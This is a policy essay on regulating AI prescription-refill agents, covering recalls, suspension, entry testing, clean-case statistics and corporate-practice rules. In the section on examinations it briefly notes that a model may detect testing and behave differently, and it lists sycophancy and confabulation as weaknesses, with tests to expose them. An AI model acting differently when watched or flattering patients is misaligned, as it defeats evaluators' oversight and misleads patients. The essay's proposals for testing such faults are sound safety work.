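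California has since added a smaller measure. Under a law in force since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. Several notices about the same manoeuvre would point to a fault shared by the whole fleet. Pharmacists could similarly report AI prescribers' dubious renewals to one state office, where staff would notice if 40 pharmacies reported the same mistake.

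The state can also ban only part of what a system does. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide and kept its cars running on city streets. The state had acted before anyone got hurt, and most passengers kept their service. A similar order could bar a refill agent from renewing lisinopril but let it keep renewing other drugs.

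By the end of November 2026, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). So a company can identify a fault well before it can repair it, and until the repair is ready, only a restriction protects the public.

Regulators would find it harder to detect an AI prescriber's mistakes than the DMV does to detect a self-driving car's. Anyone on the road can see a car drive into a construction site, but a wrongly renewed prescription looks like any other until the patient falls ill.

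### Recalls of AI devices

Medical devices give a better idea of how long hidden faults last. The FDA's term *recall* can mean correcting a product or removing it, and manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves. Ren, Zheng and colleagues traced 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Companies had recalled 43 of them, and few devices left the market permanently.

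The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A refill agent that issued a million renewals a year would issue about 1.25 million in that time.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that took the 510(k) route. At the end of the study, 59.3% were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years. A company may send out a fix long before the FDA closes a recall, so an open recall does not prove that patients still face the fault, but the public record does not make clear which devices are safe again.

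Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of the 162 recalls in their sample to software design, the most common cause, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. Removal and repair should suit this kind of fault well, because every copy shares the same design and one correction can fix them all.

AI prescribers consist of software alone, and companies appear to recall such products less often. In the sample that Ren and colleagues used, companies recalled 2.1% of standalone software products and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Software may cause fewer problems, or companies may fix it through routine updates, which Lee and colleagues could count only if the company had labelled them as recalls. An unannounced update may protect patients quickly, but neither the regulator nor rivals whose products might share the fault learn about it.

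Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies data to confirm them. Utah's agreements already have a time limit. Unlike suspension, an expiry date removes a product even if nobody has noticed the harm. It also forces the state to plan for when patients can no longer use the service.

### Patients left without a prescriber

The opioid cases show what can happen to patients when a prescriber is removed. Soliman told the American Economic Association that the price of diverted pills rose by 30–40% in areas where the authorities had removed a doctor. Heroin overdose deaths rose by 50%, probably because people who already used opioids switched to heroin. Removal still saved lives overall, because prescription opioid deaths fell by two for every additional heroin death. Some places have tried to reduce the harm by quickly expanding treatment for pain and addiction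 after action against a clinic, according to a study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Law Enforcement Disruption of Drug Markets and Overdose*.

People on blood pressure drugs may go without them if they lose their prescriber, though they are unlikely to turn to a dealer. Suddenly stopping some of these drugs, such as beta blockers, can be dangerous in itself, and many antidepressants cause withdrawal symptoms.

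Suspending an AI prescriber would also affect far more patients than suspending one doctor. If each renewal lasts 90 days, a system that issues a million renewals a year has about 250,000 patients. After a suspension, about 2,740 of them would run out of medicine every day. At five minutes per renewal, replacing the AI would take 29 physicians working eight hours a day. If the service had grown because its patients could not find a doctor, those physicians would be hard to find at short notice. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a large service even when the evidence is strong.

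The Cicero Institute's act tries to prepare for this by requiring every applicant to have an approved "Wind-Down and Continuity Plan" for insolvency, revocation or withdrawal from the market. The plan must name a successor, such as a state repository, to receive all patient data within 72 hours in a format other systems can read. The company must set aside money for the transfer, and its insurance must cover later malpractice claims for the state's legal time limit plus one year. If the company does not carry out the plan, the director can seize its bond and carry out the plan instead.

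These rules do more to protect records and lawsuits than to keep treatment going. The act specifies who receives the patient's file, but not who renews the prescription. The minimum bond is $50,000, or 20 cents each for 250,000 patients. The director can set a higher amount, but it would have to be far higher to pay doctors for even a few weeks of renewals.

A state could require the plan to name clinicians who have agreed to take over and tie the bond to the number of patients. It could also limit a service's growth until enough clinicians have signed up. If the fault lay only in the agent's final decisions, the agent could continue to collect information for those clinicians, as Cruise's cars could continue operating with a safety driver. If the agent had misread the kidney tests, the clinicians would need the original laboratory results. Patients might depend on short emergency refills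 from their pharmacist until someone had checked the results.

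## Whether entry tests and practice standards can be written for AI

Suspending an AI prescriber protects patients only after someone has found a fault, and it can leave thousands of them short of medicine. It would be better to keep a dangerous system from ever prescribing. States try to do this with doctors by requiring a degree, examinations and supervised training. The same approach can work for AI only if regulators can write tests that predict how a system will treat patients, and can then say how well it must keep performing.

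### What entry requirements did for patients

Medical training became standardised after the Flexner Report of 1910, so a board that has never met Dr Hale knows roughly what she learned. It is harder to say how many patients the reforms saved, because medicine itself was changing quickly at the time.

Midwife licensing provides better evidence. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home, and one doctor or midwife had sole responsibility for the mother. If licensing made midwives safer, fewer mothers should have died. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, using records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began to license midwives at different times. They estimated that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7–8%, which would have prevented roughly 50 of the about 700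 deaths per 100,000 live births at the time.

Hygiene was improving everywhere in those years, which could have reduced deaths among mothers. Anderson and colleagues therefore examined deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. They found no sign that hygiene explained the fall among mothers.

The states' requirements differed widely. California, Washington and Wisconsin required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination. Mississippi required neither and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. North Carolina did not license midwives until 1935, but it required them to wash their hands before touching a patient and to have the family call a physician if complications arose. A few plain rules and a duty to refer difficult cases may account for some of the benefit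 that people credit to examinations. Utah's refill pilots rely on similar limits.

Later research on nurse practitioners is less favourable to strict requirements. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare states that restrict nurse practitioners with states that let them work more independently. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, and the study found no evidence that they changed quality or safety. Physicians also earned more where nurse practitioners had less independence. In a presentation to Wisconsin lawmakers, Nunn cited similar price rises from stricter licensing of dentists, and an estimate that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17–27%.

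Most evidence suggests that strict limits on nurse practitioners do not improve the quality of care. EconoFact describes a comparison of states that found no link between the strictness of their rules and the quality of primary care for Medicare patients. Slides published by NCSBN (2024), the association of nursing boards, cite a randomised trial in which patients of nurse practitioners and physicians did equally well. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health higher after states gave nurse practitioners independence.

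In a less reassuring working paper, Ahn found that independence led to more diagnoses of common chronic diseases, but adults rated their own health lower, and nurse practitioners showed limited adherence to antibiotic prescribing guidelines. Ratings by patients and parents are rough measures, so the conflicting findings on general health are hard to reconcile. The antibiotic finding matters more for AI, because it suggests overall quality can look fine while prescribing gets worse.

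Licensing seems to have helped most where there had been no rules. Restricting nurses who already had years of training mainly raised prices. AI prescribers are closer to the midwives of 1900, since they have no common entry standard. But a standard that is too expensive to meet could do harm. Anderson and colleagues point out that patients who lose access to a licensed service may turn to a cheaper and worse one, which in this case could be an unlicensed chatbot.

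### What an examination shows about a model

Examiners ask Dr Hale a few hundred questions and infer that she can handle thousands of situations they did not ask about. The inference is reasonable because people who can answer such questions have usually learned much else too. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that work that looks competent is no longer good evidence of real competence, because AI can produce it so easily.

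A model's developer may have trained it on the examination questions themselves, or on websites that discuss the answers. A high score could then come partly from memory. Examiners can write new cases, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every case the model receives, so examiners would have to treat each case as public once they had used it.

A model's mistakes also differ from a doctor's. Any doctor who knows when lisinopril is dangerous can tell which of two blood tests is newer. The faulty refill agent in the previous section could explain the kidney guidelines perfectly and still mistake an old result for the latest one. A written examination would miss this fault if it printed the right result in the question. Bressman lists several other weaknesses that can coexist with excellent scores, and a regulator could design cases to expose them:

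| Weakness | A test for a refill agent |
|---|---|
| Confabulation, or making up facts | Remove the kidney result from the record and see whether the agent asks for one |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Have the patient insist that his doctor doubled the dose, although the pharmacy record shows no change |
| Brittleness | Present the same case with different wording and another date format |
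| Unpredictable variability | Run an identical case 50 times and count the different decisions |

These tests are useful only if examiners run them on the whole service, including its instructions and its connection to pharmacy records.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with patients. A later update can remove an ability that the tested version had, whereas Dr Hale's pass from 15 years ago is still some evidence of her ability.

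Passing a faulty AI system also does more damage than passing one bad doctor, because every copy of the system makes the same mistake. So although an examination is a good way to reject bad systems, a pass should only allow a system to move on to supervised work with patients.

### How many clean cases are enough

New doctors spend at least a year treating patients under supervision, and Bressman and his co-authors would put AI through a similar "residency". For AI, a state can calculate how much such a trial proves. Suppose a system makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a serious error is:

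(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A dangerous system could get through a short trial by luck. To limit that risk, statisticians calculate the error rate at which a trial of *n* cases would have no errors only 5% of the time. This rate, called the upper 95% limit, is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Doctronic's first phase has 250 cases for each medication group, so if a group has no errors, its limit is about 1.2%.

| Clean cases in a row | Upper 95% limit on the serious error rate | Serious errors this would allow in a million renewals |
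|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the trial cannot show this. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, a company needs about 30,000 cases without one. If reviewers find one, the company needs about 47,000 cases in total.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss half, the limit after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%, and the company needs 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. This is realistic, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial missed many of ChatGPT's planted mistakes.

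A trial may also include too few patients with a rare risk to show that the agent handles them safely. Suppose 2% of people who ask for lisinopril have failing kidneys. A trial of 250 patients would include about five of them. Even if the agent handled all five correctly, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 45%. A trial of 30,000 would include about 600, and handling all of them correctly would lower that limit to 0.5%. It would be cheaper to recruit extra patients with kidney disease, or to test the agent on such patients' old records, which would focus testing on the cases most likely to go wrong.

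A large company could feasibly run a trial of 30,000 renewals. At one minute per review, the trial would take 500 hours of physicians' time, or about a month's work for three physicians. Allowing five minutes, enough for a proper check, would raise the total to 2,500 hours. The company with 10,000 renewals a day would collect the cases in three days if it had enough reviewers. A small company might need years, so the state could let it start with fewer patients and a narrower list of drugs until its record grew.

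The Cicero Institute's model act lets the state require physicians to review "a defined number" of cases before it relaxes supervision. The act does not set the number, so the director could choose 250 or 30,000. The number should depend on how much harm an error could do, since a wrong acne cream is far less dangerous than a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

### Agreement with doctors and effects on patients

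Reviewers in Utah mostly record whether they agree with the AI. This takes little time and money, and it catches decisions that a doctor can see are wrong. But it counts every disagreement equally. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions and the doctor objects to 20, the agreement rate is 98% whether the objections concern paperwork or danger to patients.

Doctors also disagree with one another. When Doctronic's first reviewer did not approve a renewal, a second reviewer approved it about two-thirds of the time. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement, but two careful doctors might not agree with each other that often. Before setting such a requirement, a state should measure how often pairs of doctors agree when they review the same cases independently.

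Even a unanimous panel of doctors may be a poor guide to the right decision. Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, describe a study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a breast cancer patient before judging whether a transplant was appropriate, but an analysis of their recommendations found that they had used only three or four. If an AI considered all 15 and disagreed with the specialists, an agreement score would not show whether the AI was wrong or had used relevant information they had ignored.

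A state could judge a prescribing AI by its patients' outcomes. For blood pressure drugs, it could count kidney injuries, hospital admissions and patients who ran out of medicine, and check whether blood pressure stayed under control. It would need a comparison group, because some patients on lisinopril end up in hospital whoever renews the prescription. Ideally, a trial would assign patients at random to AI renewals or ordinary care. Outcomes take months to appear and serious ones are rare, so the state would still need doctors' reviews as an early warning.

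Chen and Gale acknowledge that most studies of medical AI use carefully selected old data, with measures that have no direct connection to patients' well-being. They call for *prospective* tests, which follow patients from the start of treatment.

### A trial of AI prescribing in transplant patients

Chen and Gale's group in Tianjin, China, ran one of the few prospective trials in which AI prescribed a drug, and published it in Nature Communications in 2025. The patients had received blood-forming stem cells from a donor and were at risk of *graft-versus-host disease*, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The disease can be fatal. The drug ruxolitinib may prevent severe cases, but doctors do not want to give it to everyone because it can suppress the production of blood cells.

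The AI model, daGOAT, tracked more than 140 changing measurements for each patient and predicted who would become severely ill. According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, high-risk patients received 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day and moderate-risk patients half that dose. Low-risk patients received only the usual prevention. The trial enrolled 115 patients at one hospital.

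Physicians and patients could change or refuse the AI's prescription, and most accepted it. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a later survey of Chinese doctors, describes how such a veto could work. The AI writes the prescription, a physician reviews it, and it takes effect unless the physician objects. This gives the doctor more control than Utah's phase two, where nobody sees the renewal first. But she has to do less than in phase one, since she can let a prescription through by doing nothing.

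The high acceptance rate shows that doctors were willing to use the system, but not that the prescriptions were right, because people tend to accept defaults and trust a machine's answer. The trial also had no control group, so if few patients became severely ill, the cause could have been the AI's choices, the drug itself or good hospital care. And even if none of the 115 patients had suffered a particular serious harm, the upper limit on its estimated rate would still be about 2.6%.

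The team has planned a larger trial that fixes part of this. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the team plans to enrol 438 patients, start in June 2026 and finish the main measurements at the end of 2027. The researchers will randomly assign patients to treatment guided by daGOAT or to standard prevention without ruxolitinib. Two or three physicians will confirm each diagnosis, and the main outcome is severe disease within 100 days of the transplant.

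A good result would show that daGOAT and ruxolitinib together work better than standard prevention. It would not show that the AI chooses patients better than doctors do, because doctors in the control group are not allowed to choose the drug. If ruxolitinib helped nearly everyone, the trial could succeed even if the AI's predictions were poor. A third group, in which doctors decided who received ruxolitinib, would separate the value of the drug from that of the AI's decisions.

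Both trials also took place in conditions very different from refilling prescriptions on a website. Transplant patients stay under close observation in a hospital that has their full records, and daGOAT makes one kind of decision about one drug. According to Shen and colleagues, most prospective trials of autonomous AI have tested other tasks, such as reading images or planning radiotherapy, and researchers have rarely tested prescribing models on current patients. The Tianjin group shows that such trials are possible, so it is harder for a refill company to claim otherwise.

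### The reasonably prudent human

A trial measures performance, but someone has to decide what performance is good enough. Under the Cicero act, the state's benchmarks must ensure that an AI service matches or exceeds "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The phrase comes from malpractice law, where courts use it to judge a single past decision. The act keeps that use but also makes the phrase an entry requirement, so the state needs a number for it.

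The acceptable error rate depends on which doctors the state compares the AI with. Suppose doctors who approve refills in 15 seconds make a dangerous error in 1 of every 500, while doctors who take five minutes make one in 5,000. An AI that makes one in 1,000 would make half as many dangerous errors as the hurried doctors but five times as many as the careful ones. It would pass if "reasonably prudent" means what most doctors do, but fail if it means what they ought to do. The legal standard of care tends to follow ordinary good practice, and hurried approval of refills is common, so companies could reasonably argue for the lower standard.

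A fair comparison also has to let doctors do what they normally do, including phoning the patient. If examiners instead show doctors and the AI the same incomplete file and ask whether to renew a prescription, both may say yes, even though a prudent doctor in her own clinic would notice that the file had no recent kidney test and order one.

An AI's average error rate can hide poor results for some patients. It might make half as many errors as doctors overall but three times as many with patients who speak little English. The act allows benchmarks to include results for subgroups, along with rates of false alarms and missed problems, but it does not require them. A state that adopted the act should require subgroup results, since patients with no regular doctor may be the most likely to use the service.

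Showing that an AI is as safe as doctors also takes a large trial. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 1% of renewals, and the state wants evidence that the AI's rate is no higher than 1.5%. If the AI and the doctors are equally safe, a standard trial would need about 4,900 renewals from each to have an 80% chance of providing that evidence. A smaller trial that found "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the AI is as safe as doctors.

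Supporters of the act could object that many patients have no doctor to see. A patient who would otherwise run out of lisinopril may be better off with an AI that is slightly worse than a careful doctor. This is a good reason to let a promising system start in areas without doctors, which the act permits, but a weaker reason to lower the benchmark. A full licence covers the whole state, so the service would also attract patients who already have a doctor.

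### Testing again after an update

Tests for AI could be divided in the way pilots' credentials are. Lovén notes that pilots need *type ratings* for particular aircraft as well as a general certificate, and he suggests similarly narrow credentials for specific uses of AI in professional work. A refill service could pass a general safety test once and then earn a separate rating for each group of drugs. If the company changed only how its agent handled antidepressants, it would need to renew only that rating, provided that tests showed no effect on how the agent handled other drugs.

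A new language model is more like a new aircraft, so strictly speaking the count of clean cases starts again from zero. Having physicians review another 30,000 renewals for every update would be too slow and could discourage companies from fixing known faults. A quicker method is to run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 stored cases. If they disagree on 1%, physicians need to examine only 300 cases, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. This comparison finds what the update changed but misses any fault that both versions share, so examiners should add new cases each time.

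The Cicero act requires annual performance reports but sets no test that a company must pass before releasing an update. However, it limits each service to actions consistent with the specifications and training data that the company submitted. A state could argue that a newly trained model falls outside that limit until the company submits new evidence. It would be simpler for the act to state which changes require a new test.

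### Who should write the standard

Doctors know which prescribing errors are dangerous, so any standard needs their judgement. But they also have an interest in keeping competitors out. In the early twentieth century, physicians blamed midwives for fatal infections after childbirth, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Anderson and colleagues cite studies from the time showing that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients. Today, physicians earn more where nurse practitioners have less independence, which is another reason for caution.

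Companies have the opposite interest, and they know which tests their own systems will pass. Under the Cicero act, the state's licensing director sets the benchmarks and may accept certification by an independent body. But the director must align the benchmarks with those of the federal government and other states as far as practicable, so one state would find it hard to require 30,000 clean cases if another had accepted 250. A demanding benchmark could also need a two-thirds vote of the board.

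Bressman's central authority would avoid that problem and could afford to keep writing new test cases, which few states could do alone. Clinicians could decide which errors count as serious, and statisticians could set the number of cases. Companies could comment on the draft but should not see the test cases or choose who marks the answers. Until Congress creates such a body, several states could pay for one together, as they already share a compact for licensing physicians. Shen and colleagues planned to ask at least 1,515 Chinese doctors who should set standards for AI prescribing. American regulators could ask patients the same question, since patients would bear the risk if the standard were too low and go without treatment if it were too high.

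## What could replace the ban on corporate practice

An AI agent that passes a demanding test can still become less safe if its owner later adjusts it to earn more money. States use the ban on corporate practice to try to keep owners' interests out of doctors' treatment decisions. The ban relies on a licensed professional standing between the owner and the patient. Autonomous AI prescribing removes that professional, so a state that allows it needs another way to keep profit out of clinical judgement.

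### How the ban works

According to the preamble of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025), the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1947 that corporations could not own medical practices, practise medicine or employ physicians. The court saw a conflict between the "economic imperatives" of for-profit companies and the needs of patients.

Most states have a similar ban, but no single federal law sets its terms. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) explains that the rules come from state statutes, court decisions, attorneys general and licensing boards, so a contract that is lawful in one state may be unlawful in another. Some states also make exceptions, such as Oregon, which lets non-physicians own hospitals and certain rural clinics, and California, which lets licensed health plans employ doctors.

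Companies usually deal with the ban by splitting the business in two. A physician owns the medical practice, which employs the clinicians and makes the clinical decisions. A *management services organisation*, which investors can own, handles administration for a fee. Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models (SB 951)* (2025) notes that digital health companies often use this structure and that the management company often also supplies the technology platform.

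A physician who owns a practice may have very little control over it. If Dr Hale sold her clinic's management to investors, she could remain its owner on paper while the contract let them replace her with another doctor whenever they liked. Lawyers call such an owner a "friendly physician". In March 2026 California's attorney general argued in a court brief that a company with this power controls the practice even if it never uses that power. The California Medical Association replied that courts should judge each arrangement on its facts and not condemn the whole structure. The case, Art Center Holdings, was still pending in July.

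### The Oregon and California laws of 2025

Oregon's SB 951, as amended in the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3410* (2025), bars a management company from owning most of a practice it manages or voting the practice's shares. The company also may not exercise "de facto control" in a way that affects care. Such control includes having the final say over clinicians' hiring and pay, how long they may see a patient, clinical standards, and prices. A contract term that breaks these rules is void, and a clinician or practice that loses money because of a violation can sue.

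The limits in Oregon's SB 951 have applied since January 2026 to structures created after 9 June 2025, and older structures have until 2029 to comply, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025). Telemedicine companies with no clinic in Oregon are exempt from the law's limits on ownership and voting, but not from its rule on de facto control, so an online refill company could not set the clinical standards of an Oregon practice it managed. A separate Oregon rule would still require physicians to own the majority of any corporation formed to practise medicine.

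California's SB 351, also in force since January 2026, covers private equity groups and hedge funds involved in any way with a medical or dental practice. The decisions they may not make include which tests a condition calls for, when to refer a patient and which treatments to offer, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also bars them from approving a practice's choice of medical equipment, according to McDermott Will & Emery. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations. Reed Smith's *California's new restrictions on private equity in health care* adds that the law excludes hospitals, public agencies and ordinary lenders.

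SB 351 might not cover an AI company, because it defines a private equity group as investors who "primarily engage in the raising or returning of capital" (quoted in Loma Linda University, 2026). A company that builds and sells a refill service primarily does other work, though a fund that invests in it might qualify. California's older and broader ban would still apply to the company.

A Vermont law comparable to Oregon's took effect in July 2026, but similar bills failed in North Carolina, Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington. In September, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill for a national ban modelled on Oregon's law.

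### Whether the ban protects patients

The ban has not kept companies out of medicine. Over 80% of American doctors work for corporate entities, up from 62% in 2019, according to *Warren, Hoyle, Wyden, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez, Subramanyam Introduce Bill* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026). A staff summary from the Oregon Legislature cites a 2023 article on the ban titled "A Doctrine in Name Only". A Wall Street Journal report blames lax enforcement and the friendly-physician model, according to *Wade's Health Law Highlights for May 19, 2026* (Carrington Coleman, 2026). Because so many companies get round the ban, comparing states with and without one would reveal little about what a well-enforced ban could do.

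Hannon (2026), in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger*, argues that the evidence linking investors to higher costs is weak and that hospital mergers are a more likely cause. That is a fair objection to laws meant to lower prices. But the ban's main purpose is to protect clinical judgement, and an owner could distort treatment without raising its price.

Enforcement cases show how much control an owner can have over a medical practice. Carbon Health's management company decided which clinicians to hire and fire, set their pay and chose their medical equipment. It also required the practices to borrow only from it, at above-market interest rates. In June 2026 the company and its co-defendants agreed to pay $4.5 million and change the structure. The California Attorney General also found billing errors and overcharges, but the settlement does not show how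 many patients received worse treatment.

The ban seems to help most when someone enforces it. North Carolina's medical board handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year mainly about corporate practice. Merkley's office says that Oregon physicians have successfully used their state's law to challenge corporate takeovers. Even an imperfect ban gives a doctor legal grounds to refuse an owner's order, but software can't use those grounds.

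### Practice Fusion and Done

Practice Fusion sold electronic health record software that showed doctors alerts as they treated patients. It asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids.

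The government alleged that Practice Fusion had 13 other such arrangements with drug companies. Some sponsors chose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, or wrote its text. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, though the department does not estimate how many they would have written anyway. In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted the opioid kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. It also had to hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

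Done, a telehealth company in California, influenced prescriptions by pressuring its clinicians. It sold subscriptions to patients who wanted Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (IRS, 2026) describes trial evidence that Done capped first visits at half the usual length and fired, or refused to hire, clinicians who would not go along. According to the same evidence, it paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds.

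After the first diagnosis, Done's software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians authorised refills for some patients who had already died. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated.

In November 2025, a jury convicted Brody and the founder, Ruthia He, of drug distribution and health care fraud, and convicted He of obstruction of justice as well. In July 2026, a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each. California's corporate practice ban had not stopped Done from distributing more than 37 million pills.

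Both companies still needed licensed people to sign the prescriptions. Practice Fusion could only influence doctors, who were free to ignore its alerts. Done needed clinicians to cooperate, and some did not. Its clinical leaders warned He and Brody of "legal consequences", and those warnings later became evidence against the pair. A company with an AI prescriber could get the same result by having an engineer change a setting.

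### Why an AI prescriber strains the ban

Most of the powers that Oregon denies to a management company have an equivalent in an AI service:

| What a management company may not control in Oregon | The equivalent in an AI service |
|---|---|
| Hiring and firing clinicians | Choosing and replacing the language model |
| Clinicians' pay | The scores that reward some answers during training |
| How long a clinician may see a patient | How many questions the agent asks before it decides |
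| Clinical standards and policies | The agent's instructions, drug list and rules for referral |

A company that builds and runs its own AI prescriber controls everything in the right-hand column. If a state applied the ban strictly, that company would be practising medicine unlawfully. But the new laws were written to protect human professionals. SB 351 forbids interference with the judgement of physicians and dentists, so if no physician judges the case, there is no judgement to interfere with. Oregon's limits also assume that the company manages a practice of licensed clinicians.

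The company could also recruit a friendly physician to own a practice that "uses" the AI. On paper, the physician would adopt the clinical rules, but the company would write them and could change them overnight. The California attorney general's argument in Art Center Holdings would fit this arrangement well, because the power to rewrite the AI's instructions is a form of control whether or not the company uses that power.

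Small changes to the rules can be worth a lot of money. Patients in Utah's pilot pay $4 per renewal, according to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day and earns $4 for each renewal and nothing for each referral to a doctor. If it cut referrals from 28% of requests, the rate for Doctronic's agent, to 20%, it would issue 800 more renewals a day and earn about $1.2 million more a year.

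That change could also be medically justified. Doctronic's reviewers thought that only about 19% of requests needed a doctor, so an agent that referred 20% might be close to ideal. But if some of the 800 patients it stopped referring did need a doctor, the change would put those patients at risk. The referral rate would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to examine which patients the agent stopped referring and why the company made the change.

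### The Cicero act's substitutes

The Cicero Institute's model act would waive the ban only as far as needed for an AI company to hold its licence and bill for its services. Companies still could not control the judgement of a licensed clinician, including a physician who supervises the AI, and the ban would still cover care by humans. For the AI's own decisions, the act would replace the ban with rules about how the company may configure and use the system.

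The main substitute is a *duty of loyalty*, which requires a prescribing service to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". The service breaks this duty if the company configures its clinical logic to favour an option that benefits the company financially over a similar, suitable alternative that is better value for the patient. This duty is more direct than the traditional ban because it covers how the service is configured, not only who owns the practice.

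The test works best when the patient has two similar options, such as two pharmacies, and less well when the alternative is no prescription at all. If an agent renewed a drug that a patient no longer needed, the state would have to rely on the general duty to act in his interest and prove that the renewal was wrong for him.

A disclosure clause further weakens the duty of loyalty. Suppose the agent renews a man's lisinopril and recommends a pharmacy the company owns, where the pills cost $15, although a nearby pharmacy charges $6. The company satisfies the duty if it clearly tells him that it owns the pharmacy, even if a doctor might reasonably have chosen another pharmacy.

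A separate rule forbids the company to steer patients to affiliated pharmacies, specialists or manufacturers unless the patient gains an objectively verifiable advantage. The state could argue that disclosure does not excuse a breach of that rule. But the listed advantages include "enhanced convenience through vertical integration", and a company could argue that ordering pills in the same app qualifies. Disclosure at least lets the man compare pharmacy prices. It helps him much less if the affiliate makes the drug, because he probably cannot judge whether another drug would suit him better.

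The act also bans advertisements and sponsored results during a clinical encounter, but a sponsor can influence treatment without showing the patient anything. Practice Fusion's sponsors helped set the criteria for alerts. An AI company could sell similar influence over the criteria for choosing a drug, and the patient would see only an ordinary recommendation. The ban also doesn't cover advertising before the visit, on which Done spent more than $40 million.

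The act lets the state's licensing director audit a company's referrals and prescriptions to detect hidden steering. If the agent recommends an affiliate significantly more often than the regional average or another suitable benchmark, the law presumes unlawful steering. The company can rebut the presumption by using its stored versions of the system's logic to show that objective reasons, such as a lower price, explain the pattern.

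Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense, because the company knows how its system works. But the director can choose not to audit. Using the regional average as a benchmark could also flag differences too small to matter. If the average is 20%, an agent that makes 100,000 recommendations would differ from it by a statistically significant margin at about 20.3%. And if every company favoured its own pharmacy, the average would rise and steering would look normal.

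The records have gaps too. As with the misread kidney tests, the act's record-keeping rules exempt parts of another firm's language model that the company cannot access. If the developer's training led that model to favour one manufacturer's drug, the prescribing company's own instructions would still look neutral. The act does not specify whether neutral instructions would be enough to rebut the presumption. The two-year limit on keeping old versions is also short, since Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts ran for about five years.

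Suppose two AI services copied Practice Fusion and Done, but with ordinary drugs, since the act bars AI from prescribing controlled ones. The act's rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule in the act | A drug maker pays to influence the agent's criteria | The company renews unneeded drugs to keep subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Broken if a similar drug was better value | Probably broken, but harder to prove |
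| Advertising ban | Covers messages shown to patients, not hidden criteria | Does not apply |
| Steering rule | Applies only if the drug maker counts as affiliated | Does not apply without an affiliate |
| Presumption after an audit | Applies only if the drug maker counts as affiliated | Does not apply without an affiliate |

The act does not define an affiliate, so a drug maker that paid the company but owned no part of it might not count as one. Federal kickback law, which prosecutors used against Practice Fusion, could still apply where a federal programme paid for the drug. A state could define affiliates to include anyone who pays the company or shares revenue with it.

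### Audits, ownership limits and separate clinical control

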